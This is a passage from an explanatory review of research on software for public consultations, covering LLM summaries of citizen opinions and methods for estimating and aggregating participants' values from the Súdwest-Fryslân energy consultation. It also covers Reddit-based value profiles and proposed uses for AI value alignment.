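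The summaries improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The cause could be the models themselves or how much fits in a short summary. Either way, one summary of the 13,400 opinions in YOUNG would probably lose a great deal. The study included no summaries written by people, so we can't tell from it whether human readers would have treated minorities better. Its ratings also did not cover invented arguments, one of the HyEnA researchers' main worries about language models.

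Consult assigns every comment to a theme, which offers some protection against invented points because an official can check each theme against its comments. A summary that isn't linked to comments is harder to check. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) compared a language-model workflow with human-written policy reports and found that the workflow recovered many of the core themes. But it also raised concerns about the reliability of the summaries and recommended the workflow as a supplement to traditional research.

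### Human readers or full automation

The case for full automation is mainly about scale. Planners in Cambridge took more than 60 hours to log and summarise 320 submissions, and Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) reports that the project team saw no noticeable difference in quality between their summaries and the AI's. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes that software take over from the teams who now read and categorise contributions, though it warns that models often under-represent minority views. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), Grossi considers it infeasible to manage very large online deliberations by hand, but he also considers how to choose a fair, representative set of ideas an open research problem.

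Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gives some support to the HyEnA researchers' case for involving people. It examined 1,980 simulated discussions among groups of five language-model agents. The groups started with about a third of the diversity of perspectives found in human citizens' assemblies. But summarising is a different task, and a model with a narrow outlook might still report other people's views accurately. Flechtner accepts language models as tools for supporting human reasoning.

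The newer evidence weakens the case for having people spend most of their time comparing arguments, as they do in HyEnA. Current tools assign comments to themes, a similar task, about as consistently as people do. People might now be more useful checking themes against the original comments and searching for rare arguments the software left out.

HyEnA's measured advantage is over ArgKP, an automatic system from 2020. The HyEnA researchers acknowledged that a prompted model might do better than ArgKP, but no published study appears to have rerun the comparison with a current model. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) offers a large annotated collection of contributions to a French citizen consultation, which could support a wider test.

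## Estimating the values behind citizens' choices

Two people can support the same policy and give the same argument for it while caring about different things. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) tried to work out what matters most to each participant in a consultation by combining that person's choices with their written reasons. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2025) added a way for software to ask people about apparent contradictions. Murukannaiah co-authored both papers.

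In this research, a value, such as sustainability or self-determination, is a standard people use to justify their opinions and actions. A person's value preferences are their ranking of values in a given decision. Choices alone reveal little about this ranking. Someone who installs solar panels may want to protect the environment, save money, both, or neither. A government planning subsidies would benefit from knowing which of these motives people have. Because people's values tend to change slowly, this knowledge could also help with later decisions.

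### The energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân

In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in a PVE on the future energy policy of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Earlier sustainable energy projects had met public resistance, which the municipality hoped to avoid. Each participant divided 100 points among six options, developed in consultation with 45 citizens:

1. The municipality takes the lead.
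2. Residents do it themselves.
3. The market decides.
4. Large-scale generation takes place at a few sites.
5. The municipality focuses on storage and becomes the "battery of the Netherlands".
6. The municipality becomes a major energy supplier for the country.

The first two options received about half of the points. Participants could also write a reason, called a motivation, for supporting each option they gave points to. In total, 876 people wrote 3,229 motivations, and the other 500 wrote none.

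Four annotators marked words related to values and agreed on a list of 18 values. The researchers studied five, chosen from those with at least 250 mentions. This kept the analysis manageable but left out fair distribution (185 mentions), equality (113) and trust (112), which could matter a great deal to the people who raised them. The table shows how many times the annotators found each of the five values in the motivations for each option.

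| Value | Municipality leads | Residents do it | Market decides | A few large sites | Storage | Major supplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost-effectiveness | 90 | 85 | 102 | 85 | 89 | 58 |
| Nature and landscape | 50 | 29 | 11 | 269 | 27 | 47 |
| Leadership | 349 | 40 | 42 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 131 | 35 | 17 | 13 | 31 |
| Self-determination | 35 | 305 | 7 | 8 | 20 | 16 |

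### From points to a ranking of values

The method represents each person by a value-option matrix, a table in which an entry is 1 if a value is relevant to an option for that person and 0 if it is not. Everyone starts with the same matrix, in which an entry is 1 if at least 20 motivations mention that value for that option. The starting row for leadership is therefore 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

The software then calculates a score for each value with the formula U = VO × C, where VO is the matrix and C is the list of points the person gave to the options. A value's score is the sum of the points given to the options it is relevant to. Liscio and colleagues give the example of a person who divides their points as (10, 20, 30, 20, 0, 20). Leadership is relevant to the first three options, so it scores 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. This person's estimated ranking is cost-effectiveness (100), cooperation (80),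 nature and landscape (70), leadership (60), and self-determination (30).

The shared starting matrix strongly influences such rankings. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so it ranks first whatever options a person chooses, and it scores 100 for anyone who spends all their points. The matrix also ignores how often people mentioned a value. Self-determination counts as much for storage, where it had 20 mentions, as for residents doing it themselves, where it had 305.

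The researchers compared five ways of using the choices and motivations:

- Method C uses only the choices, as in the example above.
- Method M uses only the motivations. It counts how many times a person mentions each value and ranks the values by that number.
- Method TB breaks ties. Someone who divides their points as (30, 40, 10, 20, 0, 0) has a score of 80 for both leadership and cooperation. If their motivations mention cooperation but not leadership, cooperation moves ahead.
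- Method MC puts motivations before choices. If a person justifies an option by one value, the software sets the entries for higher-ranked values they did not mention to 0 for that option, and then recalculates the scores.
- Method MO compares motivations for different options. Suppose someone justifies the municipality taking the lead by leadership, and residents doing it themselves by self-determination. The software then treats self-determination as irrelevant to the municipality option and leadership as irrelevant to the residents option.

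To see the effect of method MC, suppose the person with 30 points on "the market decides" writes only one motivation, which supports that option only because of leadership. Cost-effectiveness, cooperation, and nature and landscape all rank above leadership, although the person mentioned none of them. The software changes the entries for cost-effectiveness and cooperation to 0 for this option, so each loses 30 points. The entry for nature and landscape is already 0. The new scores are (70, 70, 60, 50, 30), and leadership now ranks above cooperation.

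Leadership is still third, even though it is the only value the person mentioned, because method MC subtracts points from competing values but adds none to the value in the motivation, and the starting matrix still applies wherever the person wrote nothing. Method M would put leadership first and leave the other four tied.

### Do people write down what they value?

Methods TB, MC and MO rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing is "deliberatively consequential": to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. Siebert and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who values online privacy. She may still post a photo of her conference talk, because recognition matters more to her on that occasion. But if she never considers privacy when deciding what to do, she probably doesn't value it.

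The researchers infer that if people choose by weighing their values, those values will appear in their written motivations. This goes further than Scheffler's point, which is about what people consider, not what they write. A participant may leave out a value because it seems too obvious to mention, or stop after giving one reason. People may also choose by intuition and justify the choice afterwards. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral choices rest on intuition rather than deliberation.

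Liscio and colleagues reply to Haidt that they treat valuing as a process of deliberation that can support public participation and make it more legitimate. They are not trying to model how individuals make moral decisions. This answer is reasonable if officials want to know which values citizens are prepared to defend in public, but it doesn't solve the problem of omissions. Method MC can still set an unmentioned value to 0 when the person thought it too obvious to write down.

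In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023), Murukannaiah and his co-authors write that values are often implicit in people's thinking and may not show in what they do or say. They conclude that software cannot infer values reliably by itself, and that people need guided self-reflection and discussion with others to become aware of their own priorities.

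### Comparison with human judgment

To evaluate the five methods, two people who knew the consultation read participants' choices and motivations without seeing the methods' rankings. For each participant, they compared up to four pairs of values and judged which value ranked higher, or marked the two as equal or the information as insufficient. The researchers drew the pairs from rankings on which the methods disagreed.

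The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them (27%). Both gave a judgment on the same pair in 269 cases but agreed in only 122 of these (45%). The kappa score was 0.247.

On those 122 comparisons, applying MO, MC and TB in that order matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as using choices alone. Siebert and colleagues had reported a ratio of 3.31. The later paper corrected an entry in their starting matrix, which had marked cooperation as relevant to the option of a few large sites despite only 17 mentions there. This correction may explain part of the difference.

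Methods M and MC also did much better than method C, while MO by itself did slightly worse. Method M came close to the combination, so the choices seem to have added little once the motivations were available. The comparison favours methods that rely on motivations, because the evaluators had read the same texts. No participant checked their own ranking, so the result shows that the software can imitate a careful reader, but it doesn't show that the software or the reader identified a person's values correctly.

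The choice of method could change the advice a government receives about what residents value most. On average, method C ranked leadership at or near the bottom of the five values, while method M ranked it first. The two best methods, M and the combined method, matched the evaluators about equally well, but the combined method ranked cost-effectiveness and nature above leadership.

### Questioning the people whose answers conflict

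When someone's choices and motivations point to different values, the cause may be a real inconsistency or a software error. For example, experts may consider sustainability relevant to a solar subsidy, while a supporter mentions only saving money. Liscio and colleagues suggest asking the supporter whether the software has interpreted their motivation correctly. If it has, the supporter can add to their reasons or reconsider their choice.

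Their disambiguation strategy determines whom to ask first. A language model labels the values in each motivation, and the software ranks each person's values twice, by method C and by method M. It then contacts the people whose two rankings differ most. The corrected labels become training data for the model, as in active learning, so each answer should also improve the estimates for everyone else.

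The researchers tested this strategy in a simulation that used the annotators' existing labels in place of the participants' answers. They started with labels for 10% of the participants available for training and added 39 more participants in each of five rounds. They compared the strategy with choosing participants at random and with a common form of active learning, which picks the motivations whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence.

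The disambiguation strategy did not clearly outperform either alternative. With all three strategies, the model came close to its best performance once it had labels for about 30% of the motivations. With labels for about 15%, the two strategies that selected people gave slightly better value rankings than the one that selected motivations, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

The way the software measures conflict may be partly responsible. It adds two points for each pair of values that the two rankings put in opposite order, and one point for each pair that is tied in only one of them. Five values form ten pairs, so the maximum is 20. If the model finds no values in someone's motivations, all five are tied in the ranking from method M, which puts it 10 points away from any ranking without ties. A person who wrote enough for a full ranking, but whose choices reverse four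 of the ten pairs, scores 8. The software would therefore question someone who wrote almost nothing before someone whose choices conflict with their motivations. The researchers did find that their strategy selected people who had written fewer motivations than average.

Liscio and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The first is that the quality of the rankings depended largely on the accuracy of the labels, which all three strategies improved at a similar rate in such a small dataset. The second is that the average distance between a person's two rankings was already 8, so a large distance was not very informative. A test with real participants could still show benefits that the simulation could not measure. For example, the questions might help people think about their priorities.

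### Do different values lead to disagreement?

If estimated values reflect something important about people, they might help explain why people disagree. Van der Meer, Jonker, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2023) tested this on Reddit comments in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* They used an existing collection of comment pairs that annotators had labelled as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing. The comments came from forums about Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter, the US Democrats and the US Republicans.

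The researchers collected 11.4 million other comments by about 19,000 of the users. A language model checked each comment for ten general values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and stimulation. Each user's profile recorded how often they mentioned each value relative to the others. Like method M, this approach assumes people mention a value more often when it matters more to them.

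The researchers hypothesized that pairs of users who disagreed would have less similar profiles than pairs who agreed. They ran 100 tests, one for each combination of the five forums, four measures of similarity and five minimum amounts of data per user. For each test they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses account for the data. They counted a factor above 3 as support for a link between values and disagreement, and one below 1/3 as support for no difference.

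Most of the tests supported no difference, and only six supported a link. Five came from the Black Lives Matter forum, where the profiles were most varied. These five used different settings on much the same data, so they are not independent confirmations. The sixth came from the Brexit forum, and the researchers thought it might be unreliable because few users had enough comments to qualify.

Errors in the estimated profiles could have hidden a real link. In a second experiment, 26 crowd workers completed a standard questionnaire about their values and said whether they agreed with 22 Reddit posts. The researchers compared these self-reported profiles with the estimated profiles of the people who wrote the posts. Most results were inconclusive, but two tests, both on posts from the Democrats forum, supported a link.

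The researchers read some of the exchanges that did not fit the hypothesis and found several explanations: some users had written too little about values, some exchanges concerned facts, and some people disagreed about only part of a comment. Adding value profiles to a program that predicts disagreement from the text improved its predictions only slightly. Van der Meer and colleagues had suggested that moderators might one day use such profiles to choose discussion partners and balance a debate, but these results give little support for doing so yet.

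### One consensus or several

A government cannot act on hundreds of separate rankings, so somebody has to combine them. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, did this for 795 participants in the energy consultation, with Murukannaiah as a co-author. Their method looks for the consensus ranking that minimises the distance

U_p = (Σ |R_i[j] − R_S[j]|^p)^(1/p).

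Here R_i[j] is the position person i gives to value j, R_S[j] is its position in the consensus, and the sum runs over all people and values. A larger p gives more weight to large disagreements. Suppose three people place a value first, first and fifth. With p = 1, the consensus position is 1, which suits the majority. With p = 2, it is the average, about 2.3. As p approaches infinity, it moves to 3, halfway between the extremes, which minimises the largest disagreement. The researchers call the rule with p = 1 utilitarian and the rule with infinite p egalitarian.

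In the energy consultation, the utilitarian rule put cost-effectiveness and nature joint first and left the other three values tied. The average put cost-effectiveness ahead of nature, with the others again roughly equal. The egalitarian rule protects people with unusual views from a consensus very far from their own, but here it tied all five values, which gives policymakers no guidance.

Combining the value-option matrices was also difficult. The egalitarian rule made every entry 0.5, because each entry was 1 for at least one person and 0 for at least one other. The utilitarian rule made every entry 0, because no value was relevant to any option for more than half of the participants. The closest was leadership, which was relevant to the municipality option for 45% of participants.

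The all-zero result depends heavily on which matrices the researchers used. Liscio and colleagues report that their combined method leaves an average of 15.7 ones among the 30 entries. That is more than half, so at least one entry would have to be 1 for a majority of people. The matrices that Lera-Leri and colleagues combined contain fewer than three ones per person on average, so they seem to record little beyond the values people mentioned.

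A single consensus may also represent nobody well, and Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues had proposed looking for several consensuses when people fall into distinct groups. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) developed a method for this and applied it to the estimated values of the 876 participants who wrote motivations. Murukannaiah was not a co-author.

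In their simulation, a software agent represents each participant and has a tolerance, which limits how far it will move from that person's values to reach an agreement. Agents connect with others whose values are close enough. Each agent then gradually adjusts its values towards its neighbours' while its starting values pull it back, and it drops any connection that exceeds the tolerance. Each group that remains connected settles on a shared set of values.

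The number of groups depended on the tolerance. The strictest setting produced 45 groups, many with one person, and looser settings produced eight, three and finally one. The researchers preferred eight as a compromise between fitting individuals closely and keeping the result easy to understand. In that version, becoming a major energy supplier was the best option for one group and the worst for another.

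The researchers set the tolerances from the distances between participants' estimated values, without asking participants how far they would compromise, so finding eight groups does not show that the municipality contains eight kinds of citizen. The groups fit individuals better than one consensus does, but this is largely to be expected when more than one answer is allowed. The researchers also derived each group's ranking of the options from its estimated values. Participants had already expressed their preferences by dividing their points, so comparing the derived rankings with those preferences would be a useful check on the method.

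### Proposed uses in policy and AI

Siebert and colleagues expect value estimates to help policymakers understand what citizens prefer and why, and to help citizens express their preferences more clearly. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a government could tailor its policies to an area if most residents there belong to the same group. They also suggest using the groups to target marketing or electoral campaigns. Campaigning is very different from consultation, and people who explained their views on energy to help their municipality might object to their answers being used this way.

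The same research is meant to help with value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. Lera-Leri and colleagues point out that most work on this problem assumes a single set of values, whereas a system that serves a community has to deal with people who rank their values differently. An AI agent that acts for one person could use an estimate of that person's ranking, for example to judge how much they care about privacy. A combined ranking could help set the rules for a system that many people share.

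Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues describe how this might work in a consultation on COVID-19 rules. A citizen's AI agent detects that her estimated values differ from those of the wider group and asks her why she supported a particular proposal. Her answer may show that the software estimated her values wrongly, that the list of values is incomplete, or that she does disagree with the majority. The researchers say people must consent to this kind of inference and be able to challenge its results. They also warn that false answers could distort the outcome, especially under the egalitarian rule, where a single extreme answer can shift the consensus.
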